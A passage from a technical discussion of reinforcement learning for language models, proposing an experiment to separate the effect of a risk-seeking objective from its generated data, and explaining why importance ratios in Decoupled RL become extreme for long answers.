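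Annealing still changes the model's behaviour and its objective at the same time. In an experiment with two models, one would train with the risk-seeking objective and write all the answers, and the other would learn from those answers using the plain reward. If the second model matched the higher pass@32 of risk-seeking training, the benefit would come from the data. If it only matched GRPO, the objective would be the more likely source, although the second model could also be held back by learning from another model's answers. The studies above each train one policy on its own samples, so they can't separate the two explanations.

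Long answers would make this experiment difficult because the probability ratios that Decoupled RL uses to correct for the mismatch between its two policies would become extreme. If the learner gives each of 1,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model writes one at a time) a probability just 1% higher than the explorer does, the ratio for the whole answer is about 21,000. Ren and colleagues limit a similar problem between successive updates of one model by averaging the ratio over the length of the answer. Doing the same here would reduce the ratio to 1.01, but the correction would no longer be exact.
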